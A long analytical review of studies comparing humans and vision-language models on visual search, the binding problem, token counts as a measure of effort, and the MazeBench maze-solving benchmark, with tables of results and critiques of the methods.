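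GPT-4o's accuracy in the colour version stays at 85% as displays grow, well below the human 98%, but this gap may have little to do with search. Burden and colleagues removed human trials with the target's centre between pixels 170 and 230 on either axis, because these targets are near the border between quadrants. If targets are spread evenly over the picture, that removes about 28% of positions. The models had to answer those trials too. GPT-4o also gave precise coordinates in the colour version, so it probably found many of the targets that it assigned to the wrong quadrant.

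The coordinate results are consistent with this pattern for GPT-4o but are less useful for the other two models. Claude declined to give coordinates for 39% of the smallest circles, and Burden and colleagues scored each refusal as an error of 566 pixels, the length of the image's diagonal. Llama gave coordinates outside the image in 53% of trials with the largest circles, which should have been the easiest.

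In the lighting task, every item is a circle shaded to look like a sphere, and one sphere is lit from the opposite direction to the rest. People found a sphere lit from below in 91% of trials, from above in 81%, from the right in 67% and from the left in 63%. GPT-4o's scores followed the same order, at about 73%, 55%, 43% and 38%. Neither people nor models did steadily worse as the number of spheres grew. Burden and colleagues suggest that the models, like people, have learned that light usually comes from above, which makes an object lit from below stand out.

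### Training GPT-4o on the digit task, and looking inside Llama

People get better at conjunction search with practice, so Burden and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on the shape version of the digit task, using 10, 100 or 1,000 pictures labelled with the correct quadrant. Its accuracy, averaged over the four quadrants, rose from about 57% without fine-tuning to 67%, 80% and 83% respectively. The training pictures had at most 49 distractors, but accuracy also improved on displays with 50 to 99, although it still declined as displays grew.

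Part of the gain came from better use of the answer format, since ten pictures can hardly teach a model to see digits. Before training, GPT-4o named the top left quadrant in only 8% of trials and gave an invalid answer in 4%. After 100 examples, it named each quadrant in 22% to 29% of trials and gave no invalid answers.

A better-balanced choice of quadrants can't fully explain the gains from fine-tuning, because they didn't transfer to every task. The fine-tuned models did somewhat better at finding a T among Ls, which they had not trained on, but no better on the combined shape and colour version, even though its digits were the same. Burden and colleagues conclude that training transfers best when the two tasks depend on the same kind of property. But the prompts also differ, since the shape prompt says that nearly all the objects are, for example, 5s and that there is a single 2, while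 the combined prompt says only that there are 2s and 5s. Using the same wording for both versions would show whether the lack of transfer is due to vision.

The researchers also trained probes on the internal activity of Llama 3.2 90B, at an early, a middle and a late layer of its language model. The colour version was resolved in earlier layers than the other two, and the combined version needed the deepest layers, which fits their expectation that combining properties takes more processing. But they held out only a fifth of 300 pictures to check each probe, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of up to about 6 percentage points. Llama was also the weakest of the three main models on these displays, so its layers are a poor guide to how GPT-4o kept its colour accuracy steady.

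### A yellow square among up to 255 other shapes

Zhang and colleagues showed the same 6,300 pictures to people and models. The target is always a solid yellow square, or a yellow cube in the 3D pictures, and it is present in half of them. The number of items in a picture ranges from 4 to 256, doubling at each step, and the nine kinds of display differ in their distractors. The models are three lightweight ones from Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with its reasoning switched off, and Gemma 3 27B. They answered 0 if the target was absent or 1 if it was present. The researchers asked them about each picture ten times, adding one to ten dots to the prompt to get some variation in answers that would otherwise repeat.

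The table summarises the models' errors, averaged over the three. A miss is a failure to report a target that is there.

| Distractors | What sets the target apart | Models' errors |
|---|---|---|
| Blue circles | colour or shape | under 5% |
| Blue squares | colour | under 5% |
| Blue squares and circles | colour | under 5% |
| Yellow circles | shape | few, rising moderately in large 3D displays |
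| Yellow and blue circles | shape | few, rising moderately in large 3D displays |
| Textured yellow squares | surface | about 50% misses at 256 items, almost no false alarms |
| Yellow circles, blue squares | colour and shape | at most 9% misses, over 50% false alarms at 256 items |
| Yellow circles, blue squares, blue circles | colour and shape | mostly false alarms |
| Yellow circles, blue squares, textured yellow squares | colour, shape and surface | in 3D, up to 79% misses and almost no false alarms |

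This design includes the control that Campbell and colleagues lacked. The models could pick out a yellow square by colour among blue squares, and by shape among yellow circles, but failed when both kinds of distractor appeared together. Small drawings or poor perception of shape can't fully explain this failure, at least in 2D. The binding account also predicts this kind of error, since a false alarm among yellow circles and blue squares means reporting a yellow square when no single object was both yellow and square.

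Across the 18 combinations of display type and 2D or 3D, the models' error rates had a rank correlation of 0.82 with people's error rates and 0.91 with people's response times. Models thus tended to make more mistakes on the displays that slowed people down. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) reports the same relation across several other visual tasks and proposes that models cannot process a picture step by step, which it calls a fundamental limitation. That claim now looks too strong for letter search, because Wick found that newer frontier models scored 98% on conjunction displays of 32 items.

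The correlations are weaker evidence of similarity between people and models than their size suggests, because rough agreement about categories is enough to produce them. Suppose people and models agreed only that the three unique-colour displays are the easiest, the other three single-property displays come next, and the three conjunctions are the hardest. Even if their rankings within each group were unrelated, the expected rank correlation over the 18 combinations would be 0.89. If they agreed only that the unique-colour displays are the easiest, it would be 0.67. A correlation within the conjunctions alone would be a better test of whether models share the finer details of human search.

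People and models differed on one of those details. People found the yellow square more easily when blue circles replaced some of the yellow circles and blue squares around it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people look only at the yellow items. In a display of 128 items, that leaves 65 to search without the blue circles and 43 with them. The models did worse with the blue circles, which suggests that they don't narrow the search in this way.

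Burden and colleagues' digit task shows the same reversal, though they don't discuss it. People did better in the combined version than in the shape version (69% against 64%), as they would if they ignored digits of the wrong colour. GPT-4o fell from 56% to 41%, and Claude and Llama also did worse. The different prompts may explain some of the models' drop, but the reversal has now appeared in two studies with different models and stimuli.

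### Default answers in crowded displays

Models had similar overall error rates on two kinds of display in the table but made opposite mistakes. They mostly answered "present" on the largest displays of yellow circles and blue squares, and mostly answered "absent" on the 3D displays that also had textured squares. When half the displays have a target, a model that misses 79% of the targets and has no false alarms still gets about 60% of the answers right.

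*Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025), a study of search in scenes with 20 to 50 objects, corrects for this with the harmonic mean of the two accuracies:

score = 2 × (accuracy when present) × (accuracy when absent) / (sum of the two accuracies)

In the example above, the accuracies are 21% and 100%, and the score is 35%. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero, whichever answer it gives, so the score doesn't show which answer a model favors. The benchmark's developers chose this measure because simpler models often default to saying that the object isn't there.

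People don't go to such extremes. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, they missed targets more often than they raised false alarms, but they took longer over displays without a target, except in the easiest searches. They seem to keep looking until they are reasonably sure. In *On the link between attentional search and the oculomotor system*, people searching for a conjunction found 86% of the targets and raised false alarms in 19% of the displays without one, so both their "present" and "absent" answers were informative. The lightweight models answered with a single digit and no reasoning, so they could not take more time to improve their accuracy.

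Whether the models lean towards answering "present" or "absent" depends on the display. Among the single-property searches, only the one with textured squares produced a strong lean, towards "absent", and adding textured squares to the conjunctions produced the same lean in 3D. Without them, the models leaned towards "present" on the conjunctions. A general preference for one answer would have pushed responses to every difficult display in the same direction. But the figures are averages over three models, so a false-alarm rate of 50% could mean that each model is wrong half the time or that the models lean in different directions. Separate results for each model would be needed to tell which.

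When asked where a target is, models tend to favour one quadrant of the picture. In Burden and colleagues' combined digit task, GPT-4o named the top right in 48% of trials, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the bottom left in 58%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku named the bottom right in 96%, although the targets were spread about equally across the quadrants. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's preference was weaker in the easy colour version, at 41% of trials. Preferences also changed between tasks, with GPT-4o favouring the bottom right when it had to find the smallest circles. This is evidence against a blind spot in one part of the picture, which would have stayed in the same place across tasks.

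Zhang and colleagues likewise found that the target's position made little difference to their models' errors, and they attribute the bias to the decision rather than to perception. They compared each picture's error rate with those of other pictures of the same kind and size, but in 71 of the 126 groups the models made no errors. Counting those groups as showing no effect of position makes the overall effect look smaller, so the evidence is a little weaker than it seems.

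People's accuracy does depend on the target's position, but for a different reason. In the combined digit task, they got 54% right when the target was in the bottom right, less than in any other quadrant. Burden and colleagues suggest that people scan the picture in order and run out of time before they reach that corner. The same percentage from a model would not support that explanation, because the model has no time limit for viewing the picture.

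### How far a shared difficulty curve reaches

Campbell and colleagues infer from the similar curves that people in a hurry and models lose accuracy on conjunctions for the same reason, interference between objects. Zhang and colleagues offer a rival explanation: some displays may contain less usable information, which would make them harder for any observer. Researchers have studied that idea in people for decades. In *The Lower Visual Search Efficiency for Conjunctions Is Due to Noise*, Eckstein (1998) argued that people's lower accuracy on conjunctions can be explained without item-by-item attention. *The psychophysics of visual search* (2000) reached a similar conclusion for simple searches.

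In such a model, the observer takes in all the items at once, but each one gives a slightly noisy impression. The more distractors there are, the greater the chance that at least one of them looks like the target. If each distractor has a probability *f* of being mistaken for the target, independently of the others, then a target-absent display of *N* items produces a false alarm with probability

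1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ

Conjunctions raise *f* even when the observer never mixes up the properties of different objects. Suppose the target and a distractor differ by 8 units on one property, the noise on each property has a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the observer says "present" if any item falls on the target's side of the midpoint. In a feature search, only the relevant property counts, so the noise must exceed 4 standard deviations to cause a mistake, and *f* is 0.003%. In a conjunction search, the observer has to add two properties. Each distractor still differs from the target on only one of them, but the combined noise has a standard deviation of √2 units. The noise now has to exceed only 2.83 standard deviations to cause a mistake, and *f* is 0.23%.

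| Set size | False alarms, feature search (%) | False alarms, conjunction search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| 32 | 0.1 | 7.2 |
| 256 | 0.8 | 45 |

This observer also misses very few targets. Its results closely resemble what Zhang and colleagues found for yellow circles and blue squares. As displays grow, accuracy stays nearly level for single properties but falls steeply for the conjunction, and large displays produce a strong bias towards answering "present". The observer shows this pattern even though it has no serial attention and no trouble with binding. A stricter threshold would turn the false alarms into misses, so the same account can also explain a bias towards "absent". The curves in all three studies are therefore compatible with both binding errors and noise alone.

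Neither explanation is complete, because difficulty also depends on the observer. Adding blue circles to the display, for example, helped people but hurt the models. Expectations about light seem to matter too. When a display of spheres lit from above or below is turned 90 degrees, the spheres appear to be lit from the side but the contrasts stay exactly the same, so an observer without such expectations should find both versions equally hard. People and GPT-4o both found the sideways version much harder. The amount of information in the picture can't explain this. A more likely explanation is experience of a world, or of photographs, in which light falls from above, though people and GPT-4o could share that experience and still search in different ways.

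Studies of the internals of open-weight models support the binding account better than accuracy curves do. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that models use a kind of position-based index to keep objects apart, and traced binding errors to failures of that mechanism. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, found that the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL had similar internal codes for coloured letters that shared a colour or a shape, as would be expected if it reused codes for properties across objects. During a search, the model's attention went mainly to distractors that shared a property with the target. The noise model above does not particularly require reusable codes, but almost any account would predict attention to distractors that resemble the target.

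There is also some evidence that a model's internal priorities shift with its goal, as human gaze does. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared maps of the regions a Qwen model prioritised with the places people looked at in 2,413 natural scenes that didn't contain the target. When the model had a search goal, its maps correlated at 0.45 on average with the gaze of people who were searching and at 0.19 with that of people viewing freely. Without a search goal, the maps correlated more with free viewing (0.48) than with search (0.35). This similarity goes beyond a shared difficulty curve, but it could arise because the model and people have both learned where things such as bottles usually stand, which wouldn't help them search scattered letters and squares.

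Haputhanthri and colleagues also tested the binding account by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL on 2,000 displays of 50 coloured letters, with at most one target each. One version learned to answer directly, while the other learned to point first, writing down the coordinates, shape and colour of one object after another until it reached an answer. Both were almost perfect on new displays with a single target. With more targets, which should make the search easier, only the pointing version stayed accurate. The direct version had evidently learned some regularity of the training displays instead of learning to search.

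The result fits the idea that handling objects one at a time prevents binding errors. However, the pointing examples also gave the model the colour and shape of individual objects, while the direct examples contained only "true" or "false", so the two versions differed in what they were taught as well as in how they answered. Direct training can also generalise in some cases. GPT-4o, fine-tuned to name a quadrant straight away, improved on displays with up to twice as many distractors as it had trained on. Burden and colleagues varied the number of distractors, while Haputhanthri and colleagues varied the number of targets and used different models, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o would have failed Haputhanthri and colleagues' test.

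## Visual search scored by the number of reasoning tokens

Accuracy can't show which displays are harder once a model gets nearly all of them right. In June 2026, Wick, an independent researcher, proposed counting reasoning tokens in such cases. The number of tokens isn't fixed in advance, so it should rise with the number of items in the display if the model does anything like checking them one by one.

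### Letters for the models, bars for the people

In the main experiment, the model looks for a red T. The distractors are black Ts in the feature displays, and red Ls and black Ts in the conjunction displays. Each display has 4, 8, 16 or 32 letters, and half of the displays contain the target. There are 400 displays, 25 for each combination of display type, number of letters, and target presence or absence. The model gets each display in a separate call, with a short question that asks for a one-word answer.

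Wick then fits a straight line to the individual trials by least squares:

tokens = *a* + *b* × set size

If the slope *b* is 5 tokens per item, increasing the number of letters from 4 to 32 adds 140 tokens. Wick compares only the shapes of the human and model curves, since tokens and milliseconds have no common scale.

The human data are 75,910 trials from a public data set, with 9 or 10 people per task. *What Are the Shapes of Response Time Distributions in Visual Search?* (Palmer, Horowitz and colleagues, 2011) describes how they were collected. People looked for a red vertical bar among green vertical bars, or among green vertical and red horizontal ones, in displays of 3, 6, 12 or 18 items. Each person did about 500 trials per combination of set size and target presence, while each model did 25. Wick matches the set sizes by rank, so 32 letters correspond to 18 bars. The comparison can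 show whether both curves rise, but not whether they rise equally fast.

### Accuracy with 32 letters

Every model was perfect on the feature displays. The table gives accuracy on the largest conjunction displays.

| Model | Reasoning before the answer | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 50 |
| o4-mini | yes | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | model decides | 98 |
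| GPT-5.5 | yes | 98 |

Each figure comes from 50 displays, so 98% means one mistake, with a 95% confidence interval from about 90% to just under 100%. The two Sonnet results differ by four displays, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in five.

The binding problem, which Campbell and colleagues blamed for the failures of 2024 models, may still explain GPT-4o's score, but it is no longer a general limit of multimodal models, at least for up to 32 separate letters. Reasoning doesn't explain the improvement, since o4-mini reasons and was close to chance, while Sonnet got 90% without reasoning. Opus rarely wrote more than a few tokens, so it should have failed if models could avoid the binding problem only by describing the letters one after another. Better image encoders or more suitable training data are more likely causes, though Wick's experiment doesn't show which. The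 experiment also stopped at 32 letters, and the lightweight models that Zhang and colleagues tested did far worse at 256 items than at 32.

### More tokens for more letters

In feature search, the models wrote at most 0.5 extra tokens per item. On conjunction displays with a target, GPT-5.5 wrote 4.98 more tokens for each added letter, and Sonnet, with reasoning on, wrote 2.76 more. The slope for o4-mini was indistinguishable from zero. Wick interprets this, together with the model's low accuracy, as a sign of giving up.

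The next table adds results for displays without a target and for a later experiment in which the model looks for a black T among black Ls. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Searcher and display | Unit | Target present | Target absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, conjunction | ms per item | 9.2 | 25.7 |
| GPT-5.5, conjunction | tokens per item | 4.98 (3.91 to 6.06) | 2.94 (2.12 to 3.76) |
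| Claude Opus 4.8, conjunction | tokens per item | 0.90 (0.34 to 1.46) | 0.07 (−0.02 to 0.15) |
| GPT-5.5, T among Ls | tokens per item | 3.8 (2.0 to 5.5) | 12.5 (10.0 to 15.0) |

On conjunction displays, people's search times rise more steeply with the number of items when there is no target, but GPT-5.5's token count rises 1.7 times as steeply when there is one. Wick suggests that the models either don't check the display item by item, or find a target first and then use tokens to confirm and locate it. Reading the models' reasoning would help to decide between the two.

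Wick presents the reversal as a general difference between models and people, but the last row of the table contradicts this. When GPT-5.5 searched for a T among Ls and could not use colour, its slope was 3.3 times as steep with the target absent as with it present, the same order as in people. Zhang and colleagues cite the reversal as a sign that the biases in their own models' answers generalise to other models and measures. The T-among-Ls result weakens that argument. The reversal also concerns how much a model writes before answering, while the biases concern which answer it gives.

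Colour may explain why the slope is low on conjunction displays without a target. A model can rule out all the black letters at once and answer "no" after checking the red ones, whereas when the target is a black T, it could be any of the 32 letters. This doesn't explain why the slope on conjunction displays is higher when a target is present.

A correlation can easily hide such differences. Over the 16 combinations of display type, set size and target presence, GPT-5.5's average token counts had a rank correlation of 0.91 with people's average times, despite the reversed slopes. Much of the agreement arises because feature search is easy for both the model and people.

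Wick compared the T-among-Ls results only with general expectations about people, saying that no human data exist for those exact displays. But the bars in the main comparison weren't an exact match either, and the same public data set includes a similar search, for a 2 among 5s. Palmer and colleagues give typical slopes of about 10 milliseconds per item for their conjunction task and 30 to 60 for the digits, so people take several times longer per item when colour can't guide them. GPT-5.5's slope rose about fourfold on displays without a target but didn't rise on displays with one.

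### Blurred letters, counting and tilted bars

A crowded display contains more small letters, so the extra tokens might reflect difficulty reading the letters rather than searching. To check, Wick shrank the displays of 16 and 32 letters and enlarged them again, which blurs the strokes but keeps the layout and colours. Both frontier models still found the target when the letters were smears a few pixels across. GPT-5.5 wrote the fewest tokens at intermediate levels of blur and more at the strongest. Sharp letters took at least as many tokens as mildly blurred ones, but they should have taken the fewest if legibility had caused the slope.

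This makes poor legibility an unlikely explanation for GPT-5.5's results. Opus wrote too little for its curve to be meaningful. Wick concedes that models may also write more about busier pictures. The number of letters alone can't explain why a model writes more, because feature displays with 32 letters took about as many reasoning tokens as those with 4. But a model may have more to describe when the letters differ from one another.

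The T-among-Ls displays address that worry too, since all their distractors are the same letter in the same colour, yet GPT-5.5's token count still rose. They also test search by letter shape alone, a control that Campbell and colleagues' search experiment lacked. Opus made no mistakes, and GPT-5.5's accuracy fell only to 96% with 32 letters. Wick didn't give these displays to GPT-4o, so we can't tell whether its failures on conjunctions came from binding errors or from confusing T with L.

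In the counting experiment, each display contains one to four black Ts among black Ls, and the model reports the number of Ts. People who have found one target often miss the next, as in radiology and baggage screening. If models did the same, their counts would be too low. GPT-5.5 gave the exact number in 99.3% of the 300 displays and Opus in 96.7%, with no tendency to undercount. The models therefore do not stop at the first T, or answer yes-or-no questions from a vague impression that the picture contains a T.

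Wick goes further and says that the models stay accurate where people would lose count. The experiment can't show this because it had no human participants and never more than four targets, and people usually recognise up to about four objects at a glance. People with unlimited time might also do equally well.

The last experiment uses short bars. People easily find a tilted bar among vertical ones but are slow to find a vertical bar among tilted ones. The models had the most difficulty when asked whether any bar was tilted in a display of only vertical bars. GPT-5.5 got all of these displays right but wrote a median of 241 tokens, compared with 69 for the corresponding displays of tilted bars. Opus hardly reasoned and got 51 out of 100 right, compared with 96 for the tilted bars. Its mistakes were false alarms, whereas the models' mistakes in the letter search were mostly misses.

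Wick notes that the wording may matter, since one question contains the word "tilted" and the other "vertical". Imprecise perception of angles could also produce the result. Suppose a model's errors in judging each bar's angle have a standard deviation of 3 degrees, and it calls a bar tilted if it seems more than 6 degrees off vertical. It would wrongly report a tilted bar in 17% of displays with 4 vertical bars and 77% of those with 32. Over the four set sizes, it would answer about 55% of these displays correctly, close to Opus's score. It would almost never mistake a bar tilted by 45 degrees for a vertical one. These numbers are only illustrative, but if the explanation is right, false alarms should become more common as bars are added.

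### Right answers with almost no reasoning

Wick ran Opus in a mode that lets the model decide how much to reason. Opus used a median of about five tokens in the main experiment and three or four in the search for a T among Ls, barely enough to state the answer. Its flat slope with perfect accuracy shows only that it did whatever the task required without writing it down, whereas the same result in a person would mean that the target pops out.

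A reaction time covers everything from the appearance of the display to the key press, but a token count leaves out the work of the image encoder and everything the language model does before its first token. That uncounted work was enough for Opus to succeed with the T among Ls but not with the vertical bars. Opus wrote very little in both cases, so its token counts don't show which task was harder for it. Wick therefore recommends reading token counts alongside accuracy, and repeating the experiments with a fixed reasoning budget for every model.

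Developers also let users choose how much a model reasons. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that reasoning made up 76.7% of GPT-5.5's cost on a set of difficult science questions at the "high" setting and 85.5% at the next setting up. If the other costs stayed the same, reasoning cost about 80% more at the higher setting. The figure of 4.98 tokens per item therefore applies only to GPT-5.5 at the setting tested.

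### Token counts as a measure of difficulty elsewhere

Most of the support for scoring by token count comes from reasoning problems presented as text. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* (2025) describes a study by Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues, who gave people and reasoning models seven kinds of problem. According to Hu and Wang's *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), the token counts of the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 had an average correlation with human response times of 0.57 within a task and 0.97 across the seven tasks.

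Longer questions can inflate such correlations, since people take longer to read them and models may write more about them. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 between question length and response time, and removed the effect of length before comparing people with models. Wick's experiments largely avoid the problem, because adding letters does not change the question.

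One objection is that token counts might reflect how unusual a problem is rather than how difficult it is. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on mazes and found that the length of its reasoning followed difficulty only when the mazes resembled those in training. On unfamiliar mazes, *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.02 between reasoning length and difficulty. But unfamiliarity with crowded pictures can't fully explain Wick's data, because crowded feature displays required almost no extra tokens.

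Token counts can also rise because a model is failing. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed human and model attempts at puzzles with coloured grids. The models tended to reason longer on puzzles that took people longer, though the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30. On the same puzzle, people took longer when they succeeded, while the models wrote more when they failed. *OckBench* (2025) likewise found that token use varied widely, and was often high, on problems that models rarely solved. GPT-5.5 made too few mistakes in Wick's main experiment for failures to explain its slope, but they could distort the slope of a weaker model.

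Hu and Wang ran two open-weight OpenAI models at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found nearly the same correlations with human times at each setting. But the setting changed the length of the reasoning only modestly, and hardly at all in arithmetic. Hu and Wang point out that a stable correlation is uninformative if the setting doesn't change the reasoning length much. Training seems to matter more, because in earlier work they cite, models trained to imitate the written reasoning of stronger models had an average correlation of 0.34 with human times, compared with 0.64 for the stronger models.

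Even a close match wouldn't show that models and people search in the same way. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) gives a similar caution about its results on content moderation. In visual search, the human slope also has competing explanations. *Covert-attention shifting superseded* models the data set that Wick uses in terms of the limits of early vision, eye movements and task strategies, without assuming that attention moves from item to item. A rising token count therefore can't establish that a model checks items one at a time.

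### Human time and model accuracy

In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) compared human response times with model accuracy instead. They argue that people handle hard pictures by working through them step by step, which takes time, and that models fail because they can't do this visually. If so, models should be least accurate on the pictures that take people longest.

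They tested this on three tasks: finding the odd one out among six geometric figures, counting up to eight shapes, and judging whether two rotated letters are the same or mirror images. The correlation between the time people took and model accuracy was −0.73 across 37 geometric concepts and −0.88 across rotation angles. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Task | People | Models without reasoning | Reasoning models |
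|---|---|---|---|
| Odd geometric figure | 78.2 | 66.9 | 76.2 |
| Counting, separate shapes, one colour | 98.7 | 85.0 | 95.6 |
| Counting, separate shapes, different colours | 98.5 | 91.3 | 99.7 |
| Counting, overlapping shapes, one colour | 69.9 | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Counting, overlapping shapes, different colours | 71.8 | 61.7 | 72.1 |
| Rotated letters | 79.6 | 56.7 | 58.1 |

Budny and colleagues expected written reasoning to help only when a model can refer to each object separately, for example by its colour. They call the results causal evidence, but the two model columns contain different models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the first and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the second. Their experiment requiring the models in the first column to reason in writing before answering is a fairer test. This raised accuracy on separate shapes by 4 to 5 points but didn't help with overlapping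 ones, as they had predicted. People's accuracy also fell by nearly 30 points when shapes overlapped, so they didn't simply maintain it by taking more time.

Opus made no errors when searching for a T among Ls, even without writing out any steps. This counts against the hypothesis when letters are separate, but Wick's letters never overlap. When o3 could use software to crop and rotate the pictures, it beat people on difficult letter rotations, scoring 89% to their 75%. It still counted eight overlapping shapes of the same colour correctly only 10% of the time, compared with 74% for people.

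## Mazes solved by turning the picture into text

In 2024, GPT-4o solved about one in ten of SPACE's mazes from pictures. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 96 of the 100 core mazes in a newer benchmark, MazeBench, without using software tools. The two results aren't directly comparable because MazeBench's core mazes are mostly smaller than SPACE's. *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) argues that even a high score doesn't show visual planning, because the models copy the picture into a text grid and search the grid in words.

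### Pixel-art mazes and exact answers

MazeBench has 110 computer-generated mazes. Each is a pixel-art picture, 1,024 pixels wide and high, with a player, a treasure and square tiles of floor, wall and traps. The player can't cross walls or traps. The 100 core mazes have grids from 5 × 5 to 13 × 13 and come in groups that vary one feature at a time, such as grid size, share of walls or colours. Eight of the core mazes are diagnostic mazes with almost no walls. The ten mazes outside the core set are 20 × 20 and have up to 25 traps.

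The model must answer whether the player can reach the treasure and, if so, give the length of the shortest path and list its moves (U, D, L, R). A maze counts as solved only if every part of the answer is correct. The prompt forbids code, calculators and search programs, and Rodríguez Salgado switched off the models' access to tools.

A random list of moves would almost never be right, but a model that always answered "unreachable" would solve 28% of the core mazes, because walls cut off the treasure completely in 28 of them. Eleven of the 21 entries in the results table scored less than that. Most of the weaker models tended to answer that a route existed when there was none. GPT-5.4 without reasoning did this in 25 of the 28 blocked mazes.

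The scoring could also reject some correct answers, because the generator stores at most 50 shortest paths per maze and an open grid can have far more. If the treasure is eight rows down and four columns across with no walls in between, there are 495 shortest paths.

### Breadth-first search on a 4 × 4 maze

The "BFS" in the paper's title stands for breadth-first search, a standard procedure for finding a shortest path. It labels the start 0 and all open cells next to it 1. Unnumbered open cells next to those get a 2, and so on until the goal has a number. In the example below, the start is at the top left and the goal at the bottom right.

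| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 0 (start) | 1 | 2 | wall |
| Row 1 | 1 | wall | 3 | 4 |
| Row 2 | 2 | wall | wall | 5 |
| Row 3 | 3 | 4 | wall | 6 (goal) |

The search spreads along both corridors at once. The left corridor ends at row 3, column 1, where the cell numbered 4 has no unvisited neighbours. The other reaches the goal after six moves. The algorithm then traces the path back from the goal, stepping each time to a cell whose number is one lower. From start to goal, the path is right, right, down, right, down, down.

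The procedure can also prove that a maze has no solution. With a wall at row 2, column 3, it would number nine cells and run out of new ones without reaching the goal.

Breadth-first search visits each open cell once, so its work grows with the number of cells. A 20 × 20 grid has 16 times as many cells as a 5 × 5 grid. Someone who follows one corridor to its end, backs up and tries the next is doing something closer to depth-first search, which may find a long route before a short one and can waste a lot of effort if the searcher forgets which cells were dead ends.

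### Solved mazes and the tokens they took

Rodríguez Salgado ran most of the models in March 2026 and added Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in April. The table shows a selection. Its token counts include the reasoning and the answer.

| Model | Reasoning setting | Solved (of 100) | Tokens per maze | Tokens per solved maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | medium | 96 | 2,090 | 2,172 |
| GPT-5.5 | low | 92 | 1,010 | 1,096 |
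| GPT-5.5 | none | 15 | 100 | 668 |
| GPT-5.4 | medium | 91 | 2,650 | 2,913 |
| GPT-5.4 | none | 12 | 90 | 782 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | default | 79 | 7,310 | 9,250 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | default | 53 | 8,040 | 15,171 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | low | 31 | 4,090 | 13,189 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none | 4 | 910 | 22,818 |

The paper emphasises the last column, which divides all the tokens a model used, including those used on failures, by the number of mazes it solved. This makes weak models look especially wasteful. Gemini 3 Flash used 14 times as many tokens per maze solved as GPT-5.5 at the low setting, but only eight times as many per maze attempted.

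Reasoning greatly improved the OpenAI models' results. GPT-5.5 solved 15 mazes without reasoning and 92 at the low reasoning setting. Without reasoning, it solved all eight diagnostic mazes but only 2 of 15 in a group where a quarter of the tiles were walls. Rodríguez Salgado concludes that the model perceives the maze well but fails at planning. The diagnostic mazes don't quite show this, because a model can solve them by locating the player and the treasure, even if it can't tell where the walls are.

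### How the models seem to do it

The direct evidence for copying the maze into text comes from Claude, whose reasoning users can read. Given an 8 × 8 maze, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote out the tiles row by row, started a path, noticed that it ran into a wall, tried another, counted the moves and kept the shortest path it had found. The paper calls this "effectively BFS in prose", but the excerpt shows trial and backtracking, with nothing like the orderly numbering of a breadth-first search.

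Rodríguez Salgado attributes the same strategy, turning the picture into text, to all the models. The evidence for the OpenAI and Google models is indirect. They solve more mazes when they can write more, and they struggle on the largest ones, but a model that followed the corridors in the picture one stretch at a time would do the same. The best-documented cases of copying the maze into text therefore come from models that solved almost no mazes, and the claim that GPT-5.5 uses this strategy is a plausible extrapolation.

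A control experiment gave two Claude models the correct grid as text. At the low reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 80% of the mazes from text and 2% from pictures, a drop of 78 percentage points, while Opus 4.7 solved 90% from text and 31% from pictures, a drop of 59 points. Both models could search a grid given as text but couldn't reliably read one from a picture. GPT-5.5 didn't take the text version, but it solved 96% from pictures, so text could have raised its score by at most 4 points.

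Opus 4.6 misread some mazes as two tiles larger in each dimension, as if it had counted an extra ring around the board. It described a 5 × 5 maze as 7 × 7, an 8 × 8 maze as 10 × 10 and a 9 × 9 maze as 11 × 11. The extra ring alone wouldn't change the path, but Opus also put walls in the wrong places. In *Lost in the Grid*, Zhang and colleagues later tested seeing and planning separately and attributed most of the performance loss from visual input to difficulty locating cells by row and column.

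Another control used a prompt that asked the models to trace the path by eye, as a person would, without building a text grid or running a search. Sonnet 4.6 began listing rows anyway. GPT-5.4 solved 17 of 20 mazes with this prompt and 19 with the usual one, a difference too small to mean much. Since its reasoning is hidden, it is unclear whether it followed the instruction.

### What happens on 20 × 20 mazes

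GPT-5.5 at the medium setting solved four of the ten largest mazes. Three were the blocked mazes, so it solved only one more than a model that always answers "unreachable" would. Its answers were limited to 8,192 tokens each, and Rodríguez Salgado takes the collapse in its performance as direct evidence of a serial search that runs out of tokens.

The individual results support this only in part:

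| Shortest path (moves) | GPT-5.5's answer |
|---|---|
| 28 | right length, wrong path |
| 30 | right length, wrong path |
| 32 | hit the token limit |
| 37 | solved |
| 40 | hit the token limit |
| 41 | wrongly called unreachable |
| 42 | right length, wrong path |

Only two of the six failures hit the limit. In three others, the model gave the exact length of the shortest path, which is hard to do without finding one. It may have written out the moves incorrectly, or it may have found a valid path missing from the answer key, if any of these mazes has more than 50 shortest paths.

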